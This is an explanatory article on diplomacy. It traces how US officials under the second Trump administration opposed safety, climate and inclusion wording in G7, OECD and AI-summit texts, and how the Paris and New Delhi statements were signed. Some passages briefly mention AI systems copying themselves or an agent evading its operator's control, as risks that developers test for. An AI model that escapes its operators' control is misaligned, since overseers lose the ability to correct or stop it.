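# The second Trump administration's stance on safety language in G7 and OECD AI texts

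## How the G7 and the OECD agree texts on AI, and what those texts said before 2025

The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum of large industrial democracies whose leaders and ministers have issued joint texts on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018. In 2023 and 2024, they called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. In June 2025, nearly five months after Donald Trump returned to the White House, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI at Kananaskis, Canada, that instead used the phrase "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" (G7, 2025). The statement does not contain the word "safety", and "safe" appears only in the title of an older action plan.

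The change came during an American effort, begun in February 2025, to focus such texts on opportunity, security and adoption, meaning the uptake of AI by firms and public bodies. US officials resisted wording on climate and inclusion. They also resisted safety language, which is wording in a diplomatic text that commits governments or firms to prevent harm from AI systems. Comparing the texts shows that the wording changed. Showing that Washington caused the change requires some knowledge of private talks between governments, and showing that the change mattered requires evidence of what governments and companies did afterwards.

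### Two bodies and one rule

The members of the G7 are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7*, six of the seven countries first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, near Paris, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The founders wanted an informal conversation among heads of government because, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview*, the French president and German chancellor of the day were tired of the formality of large international organisations. The G7 therefore has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates each year, and the presiding government hosts the meetings and drafts the texts, which are not legally enforceable.

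The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a more formal body than the G7. It has 38 member countries, including all of the G7, and it has a convention, a permanent staff and a governing Council. The Council can adopt Decisions, which are legally binding on members, but for AI it chose a Recommendation. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) asks governments to "promote and implement" a set of principles. An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment without legal force, though members expect each other to do their best to honour it.

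Both bodies work by consensus. Under Article 6 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development*, the members make recommendations "by mutual agreement of all the Members". The G7 has no charter with such a rule, but a text that begins "We, the Leaders of the G7" needs the assent of every leader. A consensus text is one that every member government has agreed to, so any of them can block a word. An OECD member that dislikes a recommendation can also abstain, in which case the recommendation goes ahead and applies to everyone else. A recommendation adopted this way is not a full consensus text, because at least one member did not agree to it.

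The presidency generally circulates a draft, and officials from each capital send back changes. The drafters put disputed words in square brackets, which come off when every delegation accepts the words or a replacement. A government that objects to "safe" can therefore keep the word in brackets without persuading anyone that it is wrong. The other governments must then decide how much the word matters to them. They can drop it, replace it, record the dissenting country's position in a separate paragraph, or give up on a joint text.

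Outsiders seldom see these negotiations, but the G7 digital ministers' declaration of May 2026 contains what are almost certainly remnants of the negotiating draft. Its passage on energy includes the words "resilience]" and "affordable]", each with a closing bracket and no opening one. The brackets suggest where some delegation held out, but not which one. Likewise, any finished consensus text shows that every government could accept the wording, but not which governments wanted it.

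Diplomats like to reuse wording from earlier summits because nobody has to argue for it again, so the loss of an established phrase is better evidence of an objection than the absence of a new one. A member's reluctance can also keep an issue off the agenda before anyone starts drafting. On economic policy, Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) argues that many of the most important issues facing the world economy have not reached the group's agenda since Trump's second term began.

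### Kinds of text

According to IDDRI, a French research institute on sustainable development, the 2026 G7 summit at Evian ended with nine consensus documents from the leaders, in addition to the declarations and communiqués that ministers for the environment, trade, finance, digital affairs and labour had adopted that spring. A leaders' statement, like the longer communiqué that used to close each summit, carries the most political weight because presidents and prime ministers put their own names to it. A ministerial declaration is an equally binding political commitment by the same governments, but it comes from the ministers for one subject and is usually more detailed.

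The presiding country issues a chair's statement on its own responsibility, and the other members are not bound by its wording. When G7 innovation ministers met in Montréal in March 2018, they agreed a joint statement on AI, which the G7 (2018) published in their collective name. The separate *Chairs' Summary* (G7, 2018) also covered matters that needed no other member's consent, such as Canada's plan to create up to 500 student work placements in AI. Chairs also use the form when agreement fails, because it lets them record what most members wanted. However, *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), a paper from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, reports that the members had agreed the Chair's Summary from the Kananaskis summit. The label is therefore not a perfect guide, and one has to check in whose name a text was issued and whether the other members agreed to it.

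### Safety and security

"Safe" and "secure" have different meanings in these phrases, but they appear so close together that removing one can look like a minor edit. Safety concerns harm from the AI system itself, through failure, misuse or loss of human control. Security concerns protection against hostile actors, such as thieves, hackers, terrorists or foreign states.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from October 2023, is a voluntary code with eleven actions for developers. The first is to test their models for a range of dangers, including models copying themselves or training other models, which could cause harm even without an attacker. The sixth is to guard against intruders and disloyal staff, in particular by protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from being copied by a thief.

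Safety and security overlap where people misuse a system. If a chatbot helps someone make a chemical weapon, that is a safety failure for the developer and a security problem for the public. The code lists weapons and offensive hacking alongside self-copying models. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, a commentary on one of its AI principles, calls the issues "interlinked" and gives the example of connected cars and home appliances, which can become physically dangerous if their digital security is poor.

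A government that drops "safe" but keeps "secure" can still address weapons, cyberattacks and stolen models. It leaves out harm without an attacker, such as a medical system that gives bad advice or an agent that escapes its operator's control. However, the OECD's principles treat robustness, security and safety as one component of "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", and in that usage "responsible" and "trustworthy" already include safety, even when the word is absent. Some governments may have justified the 2025 phrase to themselves this way, but that does not explain why "safe", which was uncontroversial in 2024, had to be removed.

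### The wording from 2018 to 2024

Canada put AI on the agenda of the June 2018 G7 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, where the leaders adopted the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The OECD followed in May 2019 with its Recommendation on AI, usually called the OECD AI Principles. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions and universities had helped to scope it. A month later in Osaka, the leaders of the larger G20 welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation.

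After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the G7 turned to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. At Hiroshima in May 2023 the leaders told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" and hold discussions on the technology by the end of the year. The communiqué, reproduced in part in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), gives only "trustworthy AI" as the common goal, although the leaders did ask technology companies to give priority to safety and security. In September the digital ministers endorsed an OECD review of the risks and opportunities of generative AI (G7, 2023). On 30 October the leaders welcomed the finished code of conduct in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), and now used the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to describe AI. The same day President Joe Biden, whom Trump would replace in 2025, signed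 an executive order on AI with the same three adjectives in its title.

Italy continued the work during its 2024 G7 presidency. At Apulia in June, the G7 leaders repeated the formula and looked forward to a pilot of a reporting framework, developed with the OECD, for companies to report how they apply the code. The OECD Council had revised its own AI principles in May, and the current text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes the changes.

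| Text | Safety | Sustainability and climate | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, Charlevoix vision, 2018 | "Foster initiatives that promote safety and transparency" | No mention | "Support and involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalized individuals" |
| OECD, original principles, 2019 | Systems should "not pose unreasonable safety risk" | "protecting natural environments" | "advancing inclusion of underrepresented populations" |
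| G7, leaders' statement, October 2023 | "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems" | No mention | "closing digital divides and achieving digital inclusion" |
| G7, code of conduct, October 2023 | Tests so that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks" | "environmental and climate impacts" | "diversity, fairness and non-discrimination" |
| OECD, principles as revised in 2024 | "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" | Adds "environmental sustainability" | As in 2019 |
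| G7, Apulia communiqué, 2024 | "We will promote safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" | "sustainable development" | "closing digital divides, including the gender digital divide" |

Safety appears throughout these texts, but its place changes. At Charlevoix the leaders mentioned it three times, each time as an item in a list, and they described AI as "human-centric". "Safe" became a standing part of the G7 leaders' description of AI only in October 2023, so the practice was less than twenty months old when they dropped it at Kananaskis. It had spread quickly, though. G7 ministers used the phrase in a 2024 declaration, in a passage on balancing innovation against "appropriate guardrails" (G7, 2024), and the Apulia leaders used it again in a passage on workers' skills.

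Climate has less history in the G7's AI texts than the other themes. The Charlevoix vision does not mention it. The code of conduct mentions it twice, once as a harm for developers to manage and once as a problem for AI to help solve. At Apulia, the leaders wrote of sustainable development but made no promise about the energy AI systems use. By contrast, the G7 covered inclusion in most detail in 2018, when gender appeared in much of the Charlevoix text.

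The OECD added security to its AI principles before Trump's return, and strengthened the language on safety at the same time. In the 2019 version, the test was whether systems posed an unreasonable "safety risk". In 2024, while Biden was still in office, the members widened this to "safety and/or security risks". They also added a provision that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

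### What the first Trump administration accepted

The United States agreed to the 2018 and 2019 texts while Trump was president. After leaving the 2018 Charlevoix summit, Trump took offence at remarks on tariffs by Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and announced on Twitter that American representatives would not endorse the communiqué.

That announcement does not seem to have affected the text on AI. The Canadian government's catalogue lists the G7's *Charlevoix common vision for the future of artificial intelligence* (2018) as one of eight separate declarations that the leaders issued on 9 June, and Trump's complaint was about trade. However, *G7 leaders commit to STI concerns*, a report in the Canadian trade publication Research Money, describes the AI vision as a document related to the communiqué and says the leaders endorsed it under the communiqué's growth theme. One could argue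 that disowning the communiqué meant disowning that endorsement too. I know of no American official who argued this, and Kirton describes the AI commitments as made "with Donald Trump fully on board". On climate, where the administration did object, the United States openly stood apart at the same summit.

The following year the administration supported the OECD principles, including the clauses on protecting natural environments and on reducing "economic, social, gender and other inequalities". The copy of the Recommendation that the OECD published in 2026 still contains those clauses and the requirement that AI systems be "robust, secure and safe", and it still lists the United States as a member.

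## What American officials said about AI safety, climate and inclusion

The second Trump administration changed AI policy at home before saying much about it abroad. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Three days later he signed a new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its opening section calls for AI systems that are "free from ideological bias". Its main stated policy, as quoted by the Benton Institute, is to "sustain and enhance" the United States' global dominance in AI for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Safety is not among those aims. The order also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

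### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President J.D. Vance presented the new policy on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series that Britain had started in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. According to the transcript, Vance's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying he would talk about AI opportunity and not safety, the theme of the first summit.

Vance said the administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" worldwide and make the United States the partner of choice for other countries. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that AI had to remain free of ideological bias and that American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship. He said the administration would look after workers, and he expected AI to make them more productive and never replace them.

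Vance attributed America's lead in AI to its open regulatory environment. His examples of bad rules were two EU laws, neither of them about AI safety. He said the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, had brought "massive regulations" on taking down content, and that the GDPR, the data protection law, left small firms with endless compliance costs. He also complained that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said the United States "cannot and will not accept". Part of his objection was to foreign governments regulating American companies at all, and taking "safe" out of a G7 text would do little to address that.

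He also said that the people who demand the most aggressive regulation are very often those who already have an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he argued, governments ought to ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. On bias, he recalled that American image generators had depicted George Washington as black, and he blamed governments, businesses and non-profits for advancing "ahistorical social agendas" through AI.

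Vance used the word "safety" five times, including when he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Near the end he said this did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window", but added that "focus matters". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile governments, and he agreed that the internet should be a safe place. The dangers he described all came from people, such as spies, censors and child predators. Most of them are security threats in the sense used earlier, and he did not mention harm an AI system might cause without an attacker.

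Vance's speech contains neither "climate" nor "inclusive". He came closest to climate when he accused friendly countries of "chasing reliable power out of their nations". He said he would like to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations, which is the nearest he came to asking for particular wording. He still wanted international regulatory regimes, but ones that foster AI instead of strangling it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, similarly notes in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* that the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration but that its officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance.

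### The AI Action Plan

The advisers delivered the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025, about five weeks after the Kananaskis summit. Most of its recommendations are domestic, but its third part, on diplomacy, has a passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The passage lists bodies that have proposed AI frameworks or strategies, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and two bodies concerned with telecommunications and internet addresses.

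America's AI Action Plan said that the United States supports like-minded nations working together on AI. But it said that too many of the international efforts had advocated "burdensome regulations" or "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas" at odds with American values, and that others had been influenced by Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

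The passage does not specify which complaint applies to which body. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so the complaint about Chinese companies probably concerns the other bodies. The complaint about codes of conduct fits the G7 better and very likely refers to its 2023 Hiroshima code. If so, "cultural agendas" is an odd description, because that code is mostly about testing, security and transparency, with a few clauses on climate and diversity.

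The plan recommends that the State and Commerce Departments use the American position in bodies such as the OECD and the G7 to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. This is as close as the administration came to publishing a negotiating instruction. It implies that American diplomats should stay in these bodies and try to change what they produce. The plan appeared after the Kananaskis statement, so it is only indirect evidence of what the delegation wanted there.

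The plan also directs the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its voluntary guide to managing AI risk, but not references to safety.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies, warns that the most powerful AI systems may pose "novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It calls for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, named the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, to test frontier models for these risks. The plan also says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". Because engineers often cannot explain a model's output, it can be hard to use such systems where lives are at stake. The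 plan therefore proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. Many researchers would call this safety research, but the White House presented it as a way to make AI more usable in national security.

### Kratsios at the United Nations and in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and one of the plan's three signatories, gave the fullest public account of the policy. A week after the plan came out, in an interview in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he described the Biden years as a period of intense discussion of "hypothetical risks". He said fear had led almost all of Biden's policy decisions and that Biden's order had set "weird, arbitrary limits around pre-deployment testing".

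Kratsios went further at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others. He spoke directly after a Chinese vice foreign minister who wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI. According to the UN's automatic transcript, Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control, and that "ideological fixations on social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" were dangers to progress. Existential risk here means the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

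The next speaker, from Denmark, said that AI systems should remain "safe, secure and trustworthy". CSIS judged that the United States was alone in pushing back against multilateral cooperation on AI, and NBC News, in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, reported that the country had clashed with world leaders. The United States kept to this position in the UN's disarmament committee, calling efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive".

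At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, which followed the one in Paris, Kratsios welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact". But he doubted that much beyond the names had changed, because too many international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" become excuses for bureaucratic management. He argued that focusing on "safety and speculative risks" would hold back competition and isolate developing countries, and repeated that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI.

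In the same speech, Kratsios conceded that earning people's trust requires policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest, and that distrust was one of two main limits on American adoption of AI. He wanted these frameworks to be national and specific to each sector. Brookings, another Washington think tank, found it noteworthy that the United States then signed the summit's declaration.

By June 2026 there was a little more room for cooperation. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the administration was "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies. But according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though the administration had not decided what to do. Nextgov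 also reported that Trump had signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government their models before release for a review of cybersecurity and national security risks. Less than a year earlier, Kratsios had complained about Biden's approach to testing before deployment. Biden's order had required reports from developers, which Trump's does not, but both presidents evidently thought the government should learn what a powerful model can do before its public release.

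### Climate, gender and diversity

Kratsios's hostility to "climate" and "equity" matched a government-wide campaign. On the day he returned to office, Trump signed separate orders, none of them about AI, to leave the Paris climate agreement, end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in the federal government, and have agencies write "sex" instead of "gender" in their documents.

The campaign reached international organisations in February 2025, when Executive Order 14199 began a review of American support for all of them, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL 2026). In March the White House budget office sent UN aid agencies a questionnaire asking them, among other things, to confirm that their projects had no DEI or climate element. These demands concerned American-funded projects. They made it fairly clear to the agencies which words would cause trouble,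 but they do not show what American diplomats wanted in an AI text.

On 7 January 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in *Withdrawal from Wasteful, Ineffective, or Harmful International Organizations* (2026) that the United States would leave 66 organisations. Some of his reasons were administrative, such as redundancy and waste, according to the radio network Michigan Public (2026). He also gave ideological reasons, writing that "from DEI mandates to 'gender equity' campaigns to climate orthodoxy", many organisations now served a "globalist project" and sought to constrain American sovereignty (quoted in Jerusalem Post, 2026).

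The administration's withdrawals from international organizations matched its rhetoric. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) lists UN Women among them. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) lists the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on climate change. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, called the decision "a colossal own goal" that would make the United States less secure and less prosperous.

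The United States stayed in the OECD and the G7, but ASIL noted that reviews of other bodies were continuing. An OECD official who received an American request to remove "gender" from a draft could reasonably have wondered what would happen if the OECD refused.

This campaign seems to explain the objection to "inclusive" in AI texts better than AI policy does. The first Trump administration accepted the OECD's clause on underrepresented populations in 2019, and nothing about AI since then obviously makes that clause more objectionable. In the G7's AI texts, inclusion largely meant closing digital divides, an aim that Kratsios shares. In New Delhi he warned that developing countries were falling behind in adoption, and he announced new American financing programmes and a Peace Corps initiative to help them. He seems to object to the language of equity much more than to the aim.

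The one reason specific to AI, worry about biased output, could explain resistance to a phrase such as "diversity, fairness and non-discrimination" in the Hiroshima code, since developers might read the phrase as a guide to what their models should produce. That worry does not explain resistance to wording about women's access to technology.

It is harder to tell from speeches alone whether the administration's objections to climate language came from its AI policy or from its wider opposition to climate policy. America's AI Action Plan rejects "radical climate dogma" in a paragraph about building AI infrastructure and the energy supply to power it, so a clause on the energy use of data centres would conflict directly with the administration's AI policy. The administration would presumably have disliked the clause anyway, since it left the main UN climate bodies for reasons unrelated to data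 centres.

Safety, by contrast, appears in neither Rubio's complaint nor the list of words for NIST to remove. The administration's resistance to "safe" comes from its view of AI, which changed as the technology did. An American negotiator might therefore have had more room to compromise on AI risk than on gender or climate.

### The case for the doctrine, and the objections

The administration's central claim is that fear can stop a useful technology. In New Delhi, Kratsios gave the example of nuclear power, which he called a "foundation for a future of abundance, abandoned and left unrealized". Vance compared AI to the steam engine and warned that overregulation would deter innovators from taking necessary risks. American business and free-market groups welcomed the argument. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech for rejecting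 regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology until its makers show it to be safe. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift".

This argument has an obvious weakness when applied to safety language in G7 and OECD texts, because unenforceable wording can hardly kill an industry. Kratsios gave a partial answer in New Delhi when he dismissed international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". But if the texts are purely symbolic, removing a word from them is symbolic too. A better answer would be that official vocabulary spreads. Biden's order used the same three adjectives as the G7 leaders' statement of the same day, and the EU based the definition of AI in its binding AI Act on the OECD's. This is probably the strongest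 reason to fight over non-binding wording, but Vance and Kratsios did not give it in these speeches.

America's AI Action Plan also lists distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the reasons for slow adoption. If people hold back because they doubt that AI is safe, governments that stop promising safety may slow adoption. Kratsios argues that trust should come from national rules about particular uses. That position is reasonable, but it does not conflict with a G7 statement that AI should be safe, because such a statement leaves each country free to write its own rules.

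Vance's argument about incumbents has some force. Complicated rules tend to protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff that small ones often cannot. Still, a self-interested request can be right on the merits, and many of those who ask for safety measures have nothing to sell. At the Security Council, the requests came from governments such as Denmark, Panama and Sierra Leone. The Hiroshima code is also a poor example of the problem, because it addresses organisations that develop the most advanced systems and places few demands on start-ups that build on them.

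The administration may not object to incumbents very much, either. It wants the whole world to use American AI, and Kratsios boasted in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in a year. However, the plan also supports models that anyone can download and modify, and cheaper computing power for start-ups and academics. Vance said only that governments "ought to ask" whom a safety rule benefits, which is a reason to examine each rule rather than avoid the subject.

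America's AI Action Plan proposes a remedy for ideological bias that could itself be called ideologically biased. It recommends that the government buy only from developers whose models are "objective", which requires officials to decide what counts as objective. It also recommends that NIST remove references to climate change and misinformation from its guide to AI risk, although both can be risks by most people's definition. The administration can answer that the purchasing rule leaves companies free to build whatever they like for other customers, but that answer doesn't apply to the NIST guide, which is meant for everyone.

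The deepest dispute is over "speculative" risk. Kratsios argues that governments should act on concrete dangers and opportunities, not hypothetical disasters. CSIS observed that other countries had repeatedly expressed concern about large-scale risks in the same debate. American officials themselves accepted in the plan that AI may soon help people make weapons, that it may create "emerging and unforeseen risks", and that nobody fully understands how frontier systems work. Helberg's phrase "real-world harms" suggests how officials might reconcile these positions. They might say that a government can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, whereas claims about human extinction are guesswork.

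The distinction is useful, but it does not settle how to classify an AI agent that evades its operator's control. Wording on security does not cover that case, and the risk is not merely speculative, because developers can test for it. The plan's research programme on AI control suggests that the White House considered it a practical problem. It is difficult to see why a government that funds such research could not accept the adjective "safe".

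Finally, Kratsios told the Security Council that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and increases the danger that governments will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". But the UN was not proposing centralised control. The next day it launched an annual discussion, which the General Assembly had approved by consensus the previous month and which António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, described as a complement to the work of the OECD and the G7.

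Other critics worry about the effects of American absence. CSIS warned of a leadership vacuum that China appeared ready to fill, and Axios (2025) warned that after an AI disaster the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to respond. The administration responds that other countries will follow American standards if they buy American technology, which explains its emphasis on exports. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* supported the aim of countering China in international bodies but found the plan's tone towards partners somewhat antagonistic. According to Tech Policy Press, an online publication, the administration seemed more annoyed by regulations and codes of conduct than by the Chinese influence it complained of.

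Most of the argument Kratsios made at the UN does not apply to the G7. China is not a member, there is no central authority to fear, and the consensus rule lets Washington veto any wording. His argument is a reason to avoid certain institutions, but for the G7 and the OECD it supports only the Action Plan's more limited instruction to stay and argue for American preferences.

### From speeches to drafts

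None of these speeches or documents contains a request to remove "safe" from a G7 or OECD text. They make such a request plausible, and the timing of Vance's speech fits, since he gave it four months before the Kananaskis summit. But an official's public position doesn't reliably predict what a delegation will do. Kratsios denounced "safety and speculative risks" at the New Delhi summit, yet the United States signed the summit's declaration.

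American negotiators work from instructions that the State Department does not normally publish. At Kananaskis they may have insisted on removing "safe", asked for its removal and accepted less on other points, or concentrated on climate and gender and barely discussed the word. Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025, and its officials had heard Vance in February, so they could also have left "safe" out of the first draft to avoid a quarrel. In that case, Washington would have changed the text without making any demand that would appear in a record of the talks.

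## The summit statement Washington refused in Paris and the one it signed in New Delhi

The United States declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. A year later it signed the declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi. Neither is a G7 or OECD text, but their lists of signatories show whether Washington accepted the wording. The host of an AI summit can publish a text without an objecting country's signature, whereas a G7 consensus text doesn't show such objections.

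### The Paris statement

France organised the Paris summit and co-chaired it with India. The closing text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, has six numbered paragraphs. In the version on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories affirmed six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
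- helping innovation to thrive while "avoiding market concentration"
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets
- "making AI sustainable for people and the planet"
- reinforcing international cooperation, to promote coordination in governance

The Paris statement uses "safe" twice, each time in a string of adjectives, and "safety" four times. In the strongest passage, the signatories declared that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They then commended the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They also promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which covers misinformation. These are the only dangers the statement explicitly calls risks.

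Safety advocates thought this was far too little. At Seoul in 2024, governments had agreed to work out thresholds beyond which the risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would be severe. They had hoped to develop proposals in time for Paris, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds, as Transformer's *Leaked*, a newsletter report on a draft, pointed out. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague. A government that disliked safety language would have found little in the statement to object to.

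Sustainability is more prominent, appearing in the title and among the priorities. The signatories also referred to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, reported that they had discussed AI and energy, for the first time at one of these summits, and welcomed an observatory on the energy impact of AI with the International Energy Agency. The statement does not use the word "climate", and the signatories did not promise to reduce energy use or emissions.

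"Gender equality" occurs once, in a list of subjects for "a global reflection" that also includes human rights, consumer protection and intellectual property. "Diversity" occurs twice, once about languages and once about "the AI ecosystem", and neither use has the meaning the word has in American arguments over DEI. The wording on market concentration takes up half a clause, and most of the companies it might trouble are American.

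In the statement's most definite undertaking, the signatories "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel, both from the Global Digital Compact that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. This part is the most at odds with American policy. In New Delhi, Kratsios gave the UN dialogue as his example of a fearful international forum.

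The organisers had nearly finished the statement before the new administration, which took office on 20 January, could have influenced it much. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission showed drafts to member governments on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted the final version on 4 February. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the governments had approved it by the evening of 6 February. The draft that Transformer published is dated 30 January and is almost identical to the final text.

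Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported on 4 February that drafts of the Paris statement seen by the news service MLex had scaled back ambitions on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance. American pressure could explain part of this, but EU governments had also submitted written comments, and the Council attributes revisions in the final version to those comments.

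One sentence on governance changed very late. In the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which is the copy the EU circulated on 7 February, the signatories said they had "worked towards a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance. The published text keeps the commitment to the UN bodies, but in it the signatories only take note of discussions in other forums, as they had in the draft of 30 January.

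### Who signed in Paris

The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, 60 signatories in all. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025), published two days after the summit, gave 61 countries plus the two organisations. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64. Some reporters counted the organisations and some did not, and a few governments probably signed late. Whichever count is right, China signed, and so did every G7 country except the United States and the United Kingdom.

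### The American reasons

The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. Many reporters used Vance's speech to explain the refusal, and DW (2025), the German broadcaster, reported his warning about excessive regulation alongside it. But Vance did not discuss the statement's clauses, none of which required anyone to regulate.

The Financial Times, in *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, cited an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks and said that language around multilateralism had put the Americans off. The Times, in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, reported that the administration had opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable" and pushed for such language to be removed. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank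 RUSI, relays another Times report that the Americans had stipulated that the statement should not refer to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

None of this is strong evidence. The Financial Times's official was at least in the room, but was anonymous and spoke for a government that had taken the other side. RUSI itself calls the American objection to diversity and inclusivity a matter of wide speculation. Still, the reports agree fairly well on two main objections, to the language of inclusion and sustainability and to multilateral institutions.

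No report says that the Americans objected to the word "safe". The closest is their reported demand about existential risk, which France had its own reasons to leave out. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer, and the draft of 30 January did not mention them. The environment and the UN stayed in the statement, so if Washington did make all three demands, it got only the one on existential risk, which the hosts had already met.

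If The Times is right that American officials pushed for changes to the text, they presumably thought some version was worth signing. Worldcrunch, a magazine that translates foreign journalism, argued that the wording didn't matter and that the real disagreement was over worldview, which may be true of Vance's speech.

### Britain's reasons

Britain had started the summit series, and its refusal was harder to explain. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government said that it agreed with much of the text, but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated these reasons to a member of the House of Lords in nearly the same words. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity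 in Paris, so it evidently had no general objection to the summit's green themes.

By their stated reasons, Britain found the statement too weak on governance, while Washington disliked its emphasis on international institutions. But a person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", nearly the opposite complaint. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributes Britain's decision to strategic alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

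Downing Street denied that it was following Washington in refusing to sign. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider declining if the Americans did. Afterwards UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal, partly because it would help British firms work with American partners.

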